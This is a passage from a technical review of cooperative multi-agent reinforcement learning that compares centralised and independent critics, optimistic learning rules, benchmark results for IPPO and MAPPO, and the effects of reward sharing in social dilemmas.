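Lyu and colleagues explain Move Box in the same way, by saying that going to the far target looks bad while the partner is unwilling to go there. The rewards alone don't create this problem, however. If each agent chose a target once and a mismatch earned nothing, the far target would be the better choice whenever the partner's probability of choosing it was above 1/11. Agents that started out equally likely to choose either target would learn to choose the far one. The difficulty must come at least partly from having to carry the box over many steps. Agents that move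 at random reach the near target much more often, so they may learn to prefer it before they have much experience of the far one. The experiment shows that a joint-history critic doesn't solve this problem, but it doesn't distinguish between poor exploration and a shadowed equilibrium as the cause.

Dec-Tiger has a similar obstacle. If each agent listens a fixed number of times and then opens the door its own observations favour, the expected undiscounted returns are as follows.

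| Times each agent listens | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 (both open an agreed door) | −15.0 |
| 1 | −14.2 |
| 2 | −16.2 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3.7 |

Listening once or twice is hardly better than guessing, because the agents still open different doors too often, which loses the team 100 points. The team benefits substantially only if both agents listen at least three times. Teams that give up listening therefore avoid the largest penalty, and a small change in behaviour gives them little reason to start again. According to Lyu and colleagues, agents with a joint-history critic were very unlikely to open the correct door together because their policies were unstable.

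This result also means that a team's failure to gather information is not enough to show that its critic is biased. Agents trained with a state critic might stop listening because that critic gives no credit for information. But the agents here stopped listening even with a joint-history critic, which can represent the value of what they hear.

In Cleaner, the agents earn a point for each maze cell that neither has visited, so the best plan is to follow different paths. Lyu and colleagues suggest that, while the policies are still changing, the agents wander and fail to clean enough of their own paths. The team then earns more when both agents take the longer path than when they split up badly, and it stops improving.

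### Critics with access to the state

A later paper by Lyu and colleagues (2023) added state critics and history-state critics to the comparison, again mostly with 20 runs per method. In Move Box, agents trained with the state critic went to the far target, whereas those trained with either history-based critic had gone to the near one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the state critic's bias may have pushed the agents out of the poor solution. The theory gives no reason to expect such a bias to help, and they treat the result as a special case.

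In the recycling task, the bias did not help. Two robots collect small items alone or large items together, while managing their batteries. Each observes only its own battery level, so to plan a joint collection it must estimate its partner's level from its own history. With every centralised critic, the robots learned to collect small items, which requires no memory, instead of large ones. A state critic has little bias for policies that need no memory, so agents trained with it settle on the same suboptimal policy as agents trained with an unbiased critic.

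The history-state critic had its clearest advantage in Predator and Prey. Three slow predators chase one faster prey on a plane, and each observes only what is within a certain radius. The team earns 10 points whenever any predator touches the prey. Agents trained with a history-state critic did better than those whose critic used the state or the histories alone, especially late in training. Lyu and colleagues think the state critic's bias kept its agents from improving further.

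In an earlier paper (2022), Lyu and colleagues found a similar advantage in Dec-Tiger, Cleaner and a box-pushing task. The history-state critic did best in all three, even with settings tuned for the joint-history critic. In Dec-Tiger, the joint-history critic clearly outperformed the state critic, as expected in a task that depends on gathering information. On many of the simpler tasks, the choice of critic made little difference.

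### Does gradient variance explain the failures?

Lyu and colleagues attribute the joint-history critic's failures mainly to noisier policy updates. They argue that this noise makes each agent's policy change erratically, so its partner cannot rely on it, and behaviour that needs little coordination starts to look better. This is plausible, but they measured gradient variance directly only in the Morning Game, the one-step game about breakfast. Over 200 trials, the update for a given action had zero variance with local critics and positive variance with a centralised critic, as the theory predicts. Both methods still learned the best breakfast, so the extra noise did no lasting harm in this game.

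The Guess Game provides better evidence that noise can affect performance. The version used in training has a third action that earns the team 5 points if both agents choose it. Guessing the partner's observation earns 0 on average, so the best policy is to take the safe 5. Agents with local critics learned this reliably, while agents with a joint-history critic were less stable. The instability grew when Lyu and colleagues raised the rewards and penalties for guessing from 10 to 100, and shrank when they used larger batches. Both results would be expected if variance caused the instability, although larger batches also give the critic better data, so the test doesn't completely isolate the policy updates.

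The evidence from Capture Target is weaker. Two agents chase a target that moves steadily to the right on a grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent's view of the target is unreliable, and they earn a point only if both reach it at the same moment. Lyu and colleagues argue that enlarging the grid increases the variance due to teammates' observations "and nothing else", but a larger grid also makes searches longer and rewards rarer. The agents and target can occupy 4,096 combinations of positions on a 4-by-4 grid and almost three million on a 12-by-12 grid. A joint-history critic has to learn values for many more joint histories on the larger grid, so errors in the critic could produce the same decline.

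The variance theorem can't settle the question because it doesn't cover the state-value baselines in Lyu and colleagues' published pseudocode. The joint-history critic may not even have had the noisier updates in Dec-Tiger or Cleaner.

The history-state critic's results also cast doubt on this explanation. With exact action values, this critic has at least as much variance as a joint-history critic, yet it performed better in Dec-Tiger and Cleaner, two of the tasks where noise was supposed to have made the joint-history critic fail. If the history-state critic's greater accuracy makes up for the noise, as Lyu and colleagues think, the joint-history critic may have failed partly because it was inaccurate. Separating the two causes would require measuring both the critic's error and the gradient variance during training on these tasks.

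### Learning rules that favour good outcomes

Local and joint-history critics fail in the Climb Game because ordinary updates average over all the actions the partner might take. Several methods give more weight to good outcomes, on the assumption that the partner will improve.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, uses two learning rates. If the reward is better than expected, the agent raises its estimate at a rate $\alpha$. If the reward is worse, it lowers the estimate at a smaller rate $\beta$:

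$$Q_i(a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(a_i)+\begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if }\delta<0\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\delta=r-Q_i(a_i).$$

(In tasks with several steps, $\delta$ also includes the discounted value of what comes next.) The agent doesn't need to observe its partner's actions, so it is still an independent learner. A failed attempt at coordination only slightly lowers its estimate of an action's value, so the agent keeps trying a promising action for longer.

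Lenient learners ignore many of the low rewards they receive early in training and fewer as they gain experience. In a simple version, an agent collects several rewards for an action and learns only from the highest. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) showed that lenience helps in a reinforcement learning algorithm and in cooperative co-evolution, where a program evolves separate populations of behaviours and tests them together.

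The Climb Game shows why these rules help. The table gives agent 1's values for its three actions when its partner chooses at random. The hysteretic learner lowers its estimates at one tenth the rate it raises them, and the lenient learner uses the best of three rewards. The last column gives the highest joint value for each action, and only a learner that has joint values can look this up.

| Agent 1's action | Ordinary average | Hysteretic | Lenient | Highest joint value |
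|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −6.33 | **6.67** | **6.63** | **11** |
| Second | −7.67 | 3.33 | 3.81 | 7 |
| Third | **3.67** | 5.42 | 5.52 | 6 |

Agent 2 also ranks its first action highest under all three alternatives, so both agents start to move towards the best outcome. The amount of optimism matters, because in this example the hysteretic learner favours the first action only if $\beta$ is less than one seventh of $\alpha$, and a lenient learner that used the best of two rewards would still favour the third action.

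Optimism can also mislead independent learners, because they cannot tell whether a low reward came from a partner's mistake or from chance in the environment. Suppose the pair of second actions gave a reward of either 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always giving 7. The average would still be 7, but an agent that remembered only the best reward would value its second action at 14 and prefer it to the action that can reliably yield 11. Lenient learners reduce this problem by ignoring low rewards less often over time, but they must make this change slowly enough to find the good outcome first.

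Joint action values solve this problem. A learner that records both agents' actions can average the rewards for each pair of actions and then choose the pair with the highest average. In the noisy game, it would estimate 11 for the pair of first actions and 7 for the pair of second actions. Claus and Boutilier proposed optimistic exploration of this kind in 1998 as a way for joint-action learners to use their additional information.

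Pareto Actor-Critic applies the same idea to policy gradients. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht introduced it in 2022 for games in which all agents agree on the best outcome, including the stag hunt. When it evaluates agent $i$'s action, it does not use the action that the others actually took. It uses the one that the centralised critic rates highest in combination with $a_i$:

$$W=\max_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}Q(\mathbf{h},a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})-\text{baseline}.$$

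In the Climb Game, agent 1's three actions therefore receive values of 11, 7 and 6. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, the expected gradients for its three preferences are +1, −1/3 and −2/3. With an ordinary local or joint-history critic, the gradient for the first action was −0.96. In experiments, the method reached the best equilibrium in a range of one-step games and earned higher returns than seven other algorithms on larger tasks. This supports the diagnosis that a centralised critic can learn which joint action is best in the Climb Game, but the update rule has to use that information.

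Under partial observability, the same optimistic updates can value an agent's action as if its partner had information that it lacks. In the Guess Game with a safe option, an optimistic critic that receives both agents' observations values each of agent A's guesses as if agent B will match A's observation perfectly. Since A's own guess is right half the time, guessing appears to be worth 5, the same as the safe action, but its true value is 0. Optimistic updates help agents coordinate on actions they could both choose, but may also favour joint behaviour that no pair of separate policies can carry out.

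Independent learners can also find the best joint policy without joint action values if they explore differently. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel present an algorithm that provably converges to an optimal team policy in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*. Agents evaluate their current policies with a variant of Q-learning and try new policies on a slower timescale, so each agent has time to evaluate its policy before its partners' behaviour changes much. Each agent uses only the global state and its own actions and costs. Because agents must observe the global state, the guarantee doesn't cover robots that each have only their own camera.

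## Benchmark comparisons of independent and centralised training

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks on which different research groups test their algorithms. Around 2020, many researchers expected centralised training to beat independent learning on such tasks, largely because of non-stationarity. Results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a collection of small battles against the game's built-in AI, contradicted this expectation. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit and observes only what lies within a fixed radius of it, and the whole team receives one reward.

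### The StarCraft results

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps. After 10 million steps, IPPO's median win rate was 80% on the difficult map Corridor, 60% on the map with six hydralisks against eight zealots, and 90% on the map with three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots. It beat QMIX, a leading centralised method that combines the agents' individual action values into one team value, on all three maps. The researchers quoted another group's figures for MAPPO, which were 0%, 9% and 80% on the same maps. Replacing IPPO's local critics with critics that received the full state made the agents perform substantially worse on several hard maps.

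They concluded that the StarCraft battles don't contain the kind of trap found in the Climb Game. Units act many times in a row, which may turn one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. IPPO still fell into the trap in a stag hunt that penalised failed attempts, so its success in StarCraft was partly due to the tasks.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) then compared IPPO with its own version of MAPPO on 23 maps, with six runs per method. The two methods had the same median win rate on 14 maps. MAPPO led by less than 4 percentage points on eight others and by 24 points on the largest battle, 27 marines against 30. MAPPO won every game on Corridor, where its previously reported win rate was 0%.

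Both methods matched or beat QMIX on most maps. These results contradicted the old ranking, because an independent learner could beat a well-known centralised method, and adding a centralised critic to that learner usually made little difference.

### Matched pairs

IPPO and QMIX differ in both their learning rule and the information they use in training. The algorithms in a matched pair share a learning rule and differ only in the critic. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran nine algorithms, including two matched pairs, on 25 tasks. The pairs were IPPO and MAPPO, and IA2C and MAA2C. IA2C and MAA2C are the independent and centralised versions of advantage actor-critic, which makes a single update from each batch of data and doesn't use PPO's clipping.

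The first four rows of the table come from Yu and the rest from Papoudakis, who ran each method five times and recorded the highest average return during training. Higher is better in every row. The agents shared parameters in every run shown. The table omits Yu's particle tasks with dissimilar agents, where they did not.

| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | IA2C | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Corridor (% won) | 98.4 | 100 | – | – |
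| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 (% won) | 69.5 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Hanabi, two players (points) | 24.00 | 23.89 | – | – |
| Hanabi, five players (points) | 20.75 | 23.04 | – | – |
| Climb Game, 25 rounds | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Speaker-Listener | −13.10 | −10.68 | −12.60 | −10.71 |
| Spread | −133.86 | −133.54 | −134.43 | −129.90 |
| Foraging, 10 by 10 grid, limited sight | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
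| Foraging, 15 by 15 grid, four agents, five items | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Warehouse, tiny, two robots | 20.22 | 21.16 | 8.18 | 8.38 |
| Warehouse, tiny, four robots | 31.82 | 49.42 | 26.34 | 32.50 |
| Warehouse, small, four robots | 19.78 | 27.00 | 6.54 | 10.30 |
| StarCraft, Corridor (return) | 17.97 | 17.14 | 18.59 | 8.97 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 (return) | 11.37 | 17.78 | 10.70 | 10.37 |
| StarCraft, three stalkers and five zealots a side (return) | 13.36 | 20.39 | 18.56 | 19.95 |

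The independent and centralised versions differ most consistently on the warehouse tasks. Robots fetch requested shelves, observe only the 3-by-3 square around them, and earn a reward only when they complete a delivery. With four robots, both centralised versions earned more reward than their independent counterparts, but with two robots the differences almost disappeared. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots can block one another in the narrow passages, while two rarely do.

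Speaker-Listener also favours the centralised critic. One agent sees which landmark is the goal but can't move, and the other can move but must learn the goal from its partner's messages. In the foraging tasks, agents collect food that may need several of them to lift it. Even with limited sight, the two methods in each pair stayed within a few hundredths of each other in the task shown, so hidden information alone doesn't produce a gap. An agent can do well there by walking to food it can see and trying to pick it up.

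In the Climb Game, all four methods settled on the outcome worth 7 per round, or 175 in total, although the best policy would have earned 275. This agrees with the theory that a centralised critic gives agents no particular help in escaping a suboptimal outcome.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, with a maximum score of 25. In Yu's experiment, MAPPO's centralised critic received the acting player's hidden cards as well as what that player could see. MAPPO scored 0.11 points below IPPO with two players, but 0.52 above it with three, 1.05 with four and 2.29 with five. The extra information doesn't explain this trend by itself, because each player holds five cards in two- and three-player games but four in larger ones. Values may become harder to learn from local observations as more teammates act between an agent's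 turns, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The StarCraft results don't show this pattern. On Corridor, MAA2C's return was less than half of IA2C's, while IPPO and MAPPO had nearly equal returns. On MMM2, there was a gap between IPPO and MAPPO but not between IA2C and MAA2C. Since the effect of centralising the critic appears under one learning rule and vanishes or reverses under the other, it can't come from the critic's information alone.

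### Newer benchmarks

In *CAMAR* (2025), a benchmark where agents move continuously through a space with obstacles, MAPPO did best and IPPO came second. However, MADDPG and a centralised version of soft actor-critic, both of which train on stored experience, did worse than independent learners using the same underlying algorithms. The paper suggests two causes: a shared critic that learned the average of the agents' values could blur differences between them, and a centralised critic's input grows with the team. Such problems may hurt PPO less because it uses its critic mainly as a baseline.

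Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared 11 algorithms on foraging, warehouse, cooking and other fully cooperative tasks, with five runs each. None was an independent learner, so the results can't show what a centralised critic adds. Scores still differed widely between algorithms with centralised critics. MAA2C scored 487.8 and MAPPO 0.3 in a kitchen task called Asymmetric Advantages, but MAPPO scored 17.1 and MAA2C 6.9 in a hard warehouse task with four robots. The researchers used default or previously published settings, which may explain some of these gaps.

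The study also found that success in StarCraft often didn't carry over to other tasks. MASER, a method with extra rewards for exploration that had done well in StarCraft, scored zero in all three kitchens. None of the 11 algorithms found an effective policy in the Coordination Ring kitchen.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of IPPO and MAPPO in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained each method ten times per scenario, tuned it separately for each scenario and gave every agent its own networks. The median difference favoured MAPPO in 29 of 32 scenarios. The exceptions were two-player Hanabi, one kitchen scenario and a battle of 10 marines against 11.

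These results support a centralised critic more consistently than the earlier studies did. Some of the 32 scenarios are variants of the same game, so they aren't all independent evidence, but a split of 29 to 3 is unlikely to be chance. Many of the differences were small. In the 12 battles of SMAX, a faster simulator of StarCraft-style combat, MAPPO's median lead never reached 0.4. In every battle, agents gained more from memory than from a centralised critic. With three stalkers and five zealots a side, for example, memory added 1.17 to the return and the centralised critic added 0.28.

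### Parameter sharing

Parameter sharing can affect performance far more than the choice of critic. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiments on ten StarCraft maps with a version of MAPPO in which each agent had its own policy and critic. The table compares those results with the results from the standard versions of both methods.

| Map (% won) | IPPO, shared | MAPPO, shared | MAPPO, separate |
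|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 98.4 | 100 | 82.2 |
| Five marines against six | 87.5 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| Three stalkers and five zealots against three and six | 82.8 | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| Six hydralisks against eight zealots | 84.4 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| **Average over all ten maps** | **93.0** | **94.6** | **64.0** |

Replacing the centralised critic with a local one lowered performance by less than 2 points on average, while removing parameter sharing lowered it by about 31. One likely reason for the larger drop is that a shared network has more data to learn from. Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing helped most where rewards were rare, which fits this explanation.

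IPPO's success in SMAC therefore doesn't show that agents could learn these battles entirely by themselves. Yu and colleagues also didn't run IPPO without parameter sharing in their ablation. MAPPO led more consistently in the 2026 comparison, where no agents shared parameters, so sharing may hide some of the benefit of a centralised critic. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

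### What goes into the critic

Programmers use the word "state" for several different inputs. Yu and colleagues tried four in StarCraft:

- all the agents' observations joined together;
- the general description of the battle that SMAC supplies;
- that description plus the agent's own observation;
- the same combination with duplicate features removed.

The joined observations worked badly, especially in large teams, because the input became very long. SMAC's own description worked better but fell short on harder maps. It omits details such as which actions the agent can currently take and how far away its targets are. Adding the agent's observation supplied these details and gave strong results with or without the duplicated information.

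This may explain why Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that a critic with the full state did worse than a local one, since the "full" state can omit information that the local critic receives. The successful inputs are also closer to those of a history-state critic than to those of a pure state critic, particularly when the network has memory.

Even the duplicates can change which method appears better. With three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots, MAPPO won 84.4% of games without duplicates and 63.3% with them, while IPPO won 82.8%. These scores varied widely between runs, so repeating the experiment could easily change the order.

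### Units that die early

In SMAC, a unit may die before its team wins, but training must still credit it with the victory. The dead unit's observation becomes zeros plus its identifying number, while the state continues to describe the battle. A centralised critic then receives a mixture of blank features for the dead unit and ordinary features for the battle, which occurs in only about 20% of steps in most maps.

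Yu and colleagues replaced this mixture with zeros and the unit's number. This "death masking" raised win rates and reduced the critic's prediction error on most maps. A local critic receives nearly the same input without masking. A comparison that leaves out death masking can therefore disadvantage MAPPO for reasons unrelated to the value of centralised information.

Placeholders for missing agents can also slow learning. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) trained networks to compute the average of two to ten numbers, with a fixed placeholder for each missing number. Networks with ordinary layers learned more slowly when more placeholders could appear. Networks with attention, which can process a varying number of inputs, learned faster. The task involved no agents, so it shows only that placeholders make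 a function harder to learn. Still, there is reason to expect the problem to affect centralised critics more than independent learners, because a centralised critic's inputs must cover the whole team.

### Clipping, tuning and the number of runs

PPO's clipping helps explain why IPPO did so much better than older independent learners. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps they tested, and lowering the learning rate did not restore its performance. They suggest that clipping prevents occasional disastrous updates and so keeps each agent's behaviour steadier for its teammates. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO also often did worse when they loosened the clipping or reused each batch too many times.

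Comparing IPPO with an older centralised method mixes the effect of the centralised critic with that of clipping. COMA has a centralised critic but no clipping. In Papoudakis's tests it was among the weakest methods on most tasks, and in the tiny warehouse with four robots it had a return of about 1, compared with 32 for IPPO. The researchers attribute its poor results to very high variance in its advantage estimates. These results are weak evidence against centralised critics in general, since MAPPO, which also has one, had a return of 49 on the same warehouse task.

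Tuning can create a gap even within a matched pair. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and reused those settings on the rest. Their StarCraft tuning task was the battle with three stalkers and five zealots on each side. Even there, IPPO's return was only 13.4, against 20.4 for MAPPO, while Yu and colleagues found that both won 96.9% of games on the same map. IA2C, which also uses a local critic, reached 18.6 in Papoudakis and colleagues' runs, so missing information alone can't explain IPPO's low return.

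The number of training steps also affects comparisons between families of methods. Papoudakis and colleagues gave methods that learn only from fresh data ten times as many steps as methods that reuse stored data, which they considered fair because the simulators were fast. The ranking could be different for a robot learning in the real world, where each attempt takes time.

Most of these studies used only five or six runs per method, which is often too few to establish a small difference. In Yu's battle between six hydralisks and eight zealots, MAPPO led IPPO by 4 points, but IPPO's results had a standard deviation of 33 points. Over six runs, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points. The 24-point gap in the battle with 27 marines is more convincing, because its standard error is only about 5. (Both calculations are rough, since the scores are medians.)

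### How averages can mislead

Averaging over whole families of algorithms can mislead, as the results from the tiny warehouse with four robots show. Papoudakis and colleagues tested three independent learners there, which had an average return of 19.6, and six centralised methods, which averaged 14.1. A reader who saw only these averages would conclude that centralised training hurts performance.

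Centralised methods beat their independent counterparts in both matched pairs, MAPPO against IPPO and MAA2C against IA2C, even though the centralised methods had a lower average overall. Their average was low because it included four methods that learned almost nothing, among them COMA, MADDPG and QMIX. The average is accurate for the methods tested, but a different selection would change the result.

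The average gap between two methods depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. SMAC contains many maps on which both IPPO and MAPPO win every game, and adding more of these would shrink the average gap without changing the results on the difficult maps. A benchmark average can help someone choose a method for similar tasks. To find out why one method did better, researchers need to change one component at a time and measure more than the return or win rate, which is usually all that benchmark studies report.

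### How much partial observability the benchmarks contain

A benchmark can hide part of the state even when agents don't need that information to win. Tessera and colleagues report that Ellis and colleagues, who created the revised StarCraft benchmark SMACv2 in 2023, found "open-loop" solutions to many of the original SMAC maps. An open-loop policy follows a plan without using its local observations, which can work if each battle unfolds in much the same way. A high win rate on such a map therefore doesn't show that agents have learned to infer what they can't see.

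Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that many widely used benchmark tasks contain too little partial observability to expose the bias of a state critic.

An agent in a Dec-POMDP may need to keep track of both the state and its teammates' likely histories, which is rarely possible to do exactly. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) explains that practical methods instead use a recurrent network, which carries a learned summary of the past from step to step. Tessera and colleagues tested whether agents need memory by training them with and without a recurrent network, using the same random seeds. They counted memory as useful if it significantly raised the return and the agents' actions also depended on the past.

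| Benchmark | Scenarios where memory helped |
|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax (several agents control one robot body) | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original kitchens | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2, kitchens with hidden information | 0 of 11 |
| **Total** | **16 of 37** |

Memory helped in exactly half of the scenarios outside the original Overcooked kitchens, which are fully observable. Agents' actions depended on the past in the full set of 37 scenarios, so agents often kept track of information that didn't improve their results.

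The SMAX results are compatible with the discovery of open-loop solutions in StarCraft, because an agent can use memory without working out anything about hidden enemies. A recurrent network can count steps, for example, which would help it follow a fixed plan. Memory can also improve a policy on a map where a simpler policy already wins.

A finding that memory doesn't help is just as hard to interpret. Hanabi is a standard example of a game with hidden information, but memory brought no significant gain there. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to IPPO and MAPPO using their recurrent networks poorly. The same could be true in Overcooked V2, so a better algorithm might show a need for memory that was not apparent in these runs.

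Needing memory is also different from needing a centralised critic. The Guess Game would fail the memory test because memory cannot recover the partner's observation. MAPPO had the higher median return in ten of the 11 Overcooked V2 kitchens, none of which passed the memory test.

To measure hidden information held by teammates, Tessera and colleagues estimated how much agent $i$'s history helps to predict agent $j$'s action once $j$'s own history is known:

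$$I(h_i;\,a_j\mid h_j).$$

The measured value was above the baseline in 26 of the 37 scenarios. However, agents with separate policies choose their actions from their own histories, so the value would always be zero if the histories and estimates were exact. Positive values must therefore come from approximations in the calculation. They don't show that an agent used information it never received, but they may still indicate how closely the agents' situations are related, since they appeared in one of the five original Overcooked kitchens and nine of the 11 with hidden information.

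Changing what trained agents observe gives more direct evidence of how much their policies depend on their observations. Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations of trained IPPO agents in two particle tasks. The agents lost more of their return in Spread, where they must cover different landmarks, than in Simple Reference, where each agent observes its partner's goal and can send messages about it. The researchers didn't run this test on the StarCraft-style battles.

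## Experiments that change the reward

The benchmark studies kept each team's reward fixed and varied the learning method. Other researchers varied the reward, either by changing how much of it the agents share or by adding bonuses during training. In several of these experiments, changing the reward made a far larger difference than changing the critic did in most benchmarks. But some researchers changed both at once and credited the critic with the improvement.

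### Independent learners in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but each agent has a reason to defect, either to exploit cooperators (greed) or to avoid being exploited (fear). In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) extended this idea to games that last many steps, where an agent cooperates through its whole policy rather than a single action. They trained pairs of independent Q-learners with neural networks in two grid games. Each agent could see 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side.

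In Gathering, two players earn 1 point for every apple they collect. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns nothing in itself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey, and both earn a team reward if they are both nearby when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more often when this reward was larger or when a larger area counted as nearby.

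The learning rule stayed the same within each game, so the differences in behaviour came from the incentives. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes a similar result for PPO in the Commons Game, where five agents harvest apples. Agents trained on the game's own reward consistently harvested too much, whatever the hyperparameters. The paper also describes a model, trained to predict rewards from data, that gives a smaller reward for eating an apple when few other apples remain nearby. Such a reward could discourage over-harvesting without any change to the critic.

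### How much reward to share

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent games, many of them social dilemmas. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built faster versions of nine such games, mostly adapted from Melting Pot, in which each agent observes an 11-by-11 window of the grid. They trained IPPO with different amounts of reward sharing. Each agent kept part of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. Apart from an overall scale, agent $i$ then learned from

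$$r_i+w\sum_{j\neq i}r_j,$$

where $w$ is the same weight as in the stag hunt: 0 means individual rewards and 1 means full pooling. The table gives the mean returns for six of the games.

| Game | Agents | $w=0$ | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.75$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 7 | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
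| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Independent learners cooperated far better when they shared rewards, even though each had a local critic. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents clean a polluted river, which earns them nothing directly. With individual rewards, the agents earned almost nothing. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point, or two to four agents can mine gold together for 8 points each. A reward-sharing weight of 0.25 was enough to bring the return close to its maximum.

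Full sharing wasn't always best. In Clean Up, the return was highest at $w=0.5$, which Guo and colleagues attribute to easier credit assignment. This fits the theory that pooling rewards adds noise. If seven agents' rewards varied independently, each agent's signal would have 2.8 times as much variance under full pooling as at $w=0.5$. Returns in Clean Up varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 340 at $w=0.5$ and 410 at $w=0.75$, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

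The Gift Refinement results are harder to explain. An agent can keep a token, which is worth 1 point, or give it away, which turns it into three tokens for the recipient. Giving is therefore worth $3w$ to the giver if the recipient cashes the tokens in, and should be better than keeping whenever $w$ exceeds 1/3. Yet the return kept rising, from 299 at $w=0.5$ to 505 at $w=1$. Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to free-ride is especially strong in this game. Another possibility is that agents learn to give more reliably when the benefit is large, since giving is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping at $w=0.5$ and three times as much at $w=1$.

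### Prosocial and inequity-averse rewards

Guo and colleagues also tested a reward based on social value orientation, a measure of how an agent wants rewards to be divided. The agent compares the others' average reward $\bar r_{-i}$ with its own and loses points if the ratio differs from a target:

$$U_i=r_i-c\,\Big|\theta^{\text{target}}-\arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\Big|.$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the preference. A target of 90° favours outcomes in which the others earn much more than the agent, 45° favours equal rewards, and 0° favours outcomes in which the others earn nothing.

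In every game, the return was highest at 90°. In Clean Up, it rose from 0.02 at 0° to 1,411 at 90°. However, an agent with a 0° target loses points when others earn any reward, so it is not simply selfish. In Mushrooms, these agents had a return of 6, compared with 232 for IPPO agents with ordinary individual rewards. Comparing 0° with 90° therefore exaggerates the benefit of prosocial rewards over selfish ones. Guo and colleagues also chose $c$ at 90° and kept it for the other angles, which may have favoured the altruistic setting.

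The 45° target resembles inequity aversion, where agents lose reward when their earnings differ from others'. Hughes and colleagues reported in 2018 that inequity aversion improved cooperation in social dilemmas whose costs and benefits arrive at different times. In the SocialJax experiments, the 45° target worked almost as well as 90° in Coins (160 against 162), but in the open version of Commons Harvest it returned 68, compared with 255 at 90°. Agents can earn equal rewards while all harvesting too much, so a preference for equality doesn't necessarily make them preserve the apples.

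### Centralised critics with individual rewards

The SocialJax experiments also tested MAPPO, which did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but did worse than IPPO with pooled rewards in Gift Refinement and one version of Commons Harvest. Guo and colleagues attribute MAPPO's unstable training to the centralised critic's large input. But in the settings they list for Clean Up, MAPPO collected 400 time steps between updates, while IPPO collected 256,000. MAPPO's learning rate was also twice as high. The small batches could have caused the instability regardless of the critic's input.

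They also say the centralised value function helps encourage prosocial behaviour. Their experiments can't test this, because the listed MAPPO settings use shared rewards and the paper gives no results for MAPPO with individual rewards.

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPPO-LCR*, did train MAPPO with individual rewards. They placed 40,000 agents on a 200-by-200 grid and let each one choose whether to contribute to five overlapping groups, made up of itself and its neighbours. A contributor pays 1 point into each group. The game multiplies the total by $r$ and divides it equally among the group's five members. Contributing therefore changes an agent's own payoff by

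$$5\Big(\frac r5-1\Big)=r-5.$$

The population as a whole gains from contributions whenever $r$ is above 1, but an individual gains only when $r$ is above 5.

Yang and colleagues ran each method 50 times for each value of $r$. With MAPPO, every run ended in complete defection below $r=5$ and complete cooperation above it. The critic received the entire grid, but the agents still cooperated only when doing so increased their individual rewards. This agrees with the theory that giving the critic more information doesn't change the incentive. The centralised critic may have made training steadier, since results varied less between runs with MAPPO than with independent PPO.

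Adding a cooperation bonus did change when agents cooperated. Yang and colleagues gave each agent 0.75 points for every contributor among itself and its four neighbours. An agent's own contribution earned it an extra 0.75 points, which should lower the threshold from 5 to 4.25. In the experiments, it fell to about 4.4. Full pooling would lower it to 1, but they didn't test that. They also didn't try the bonus with independent PPO, so they didn't establish whether it needs a centralised critic to work.

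### Quantum Frog

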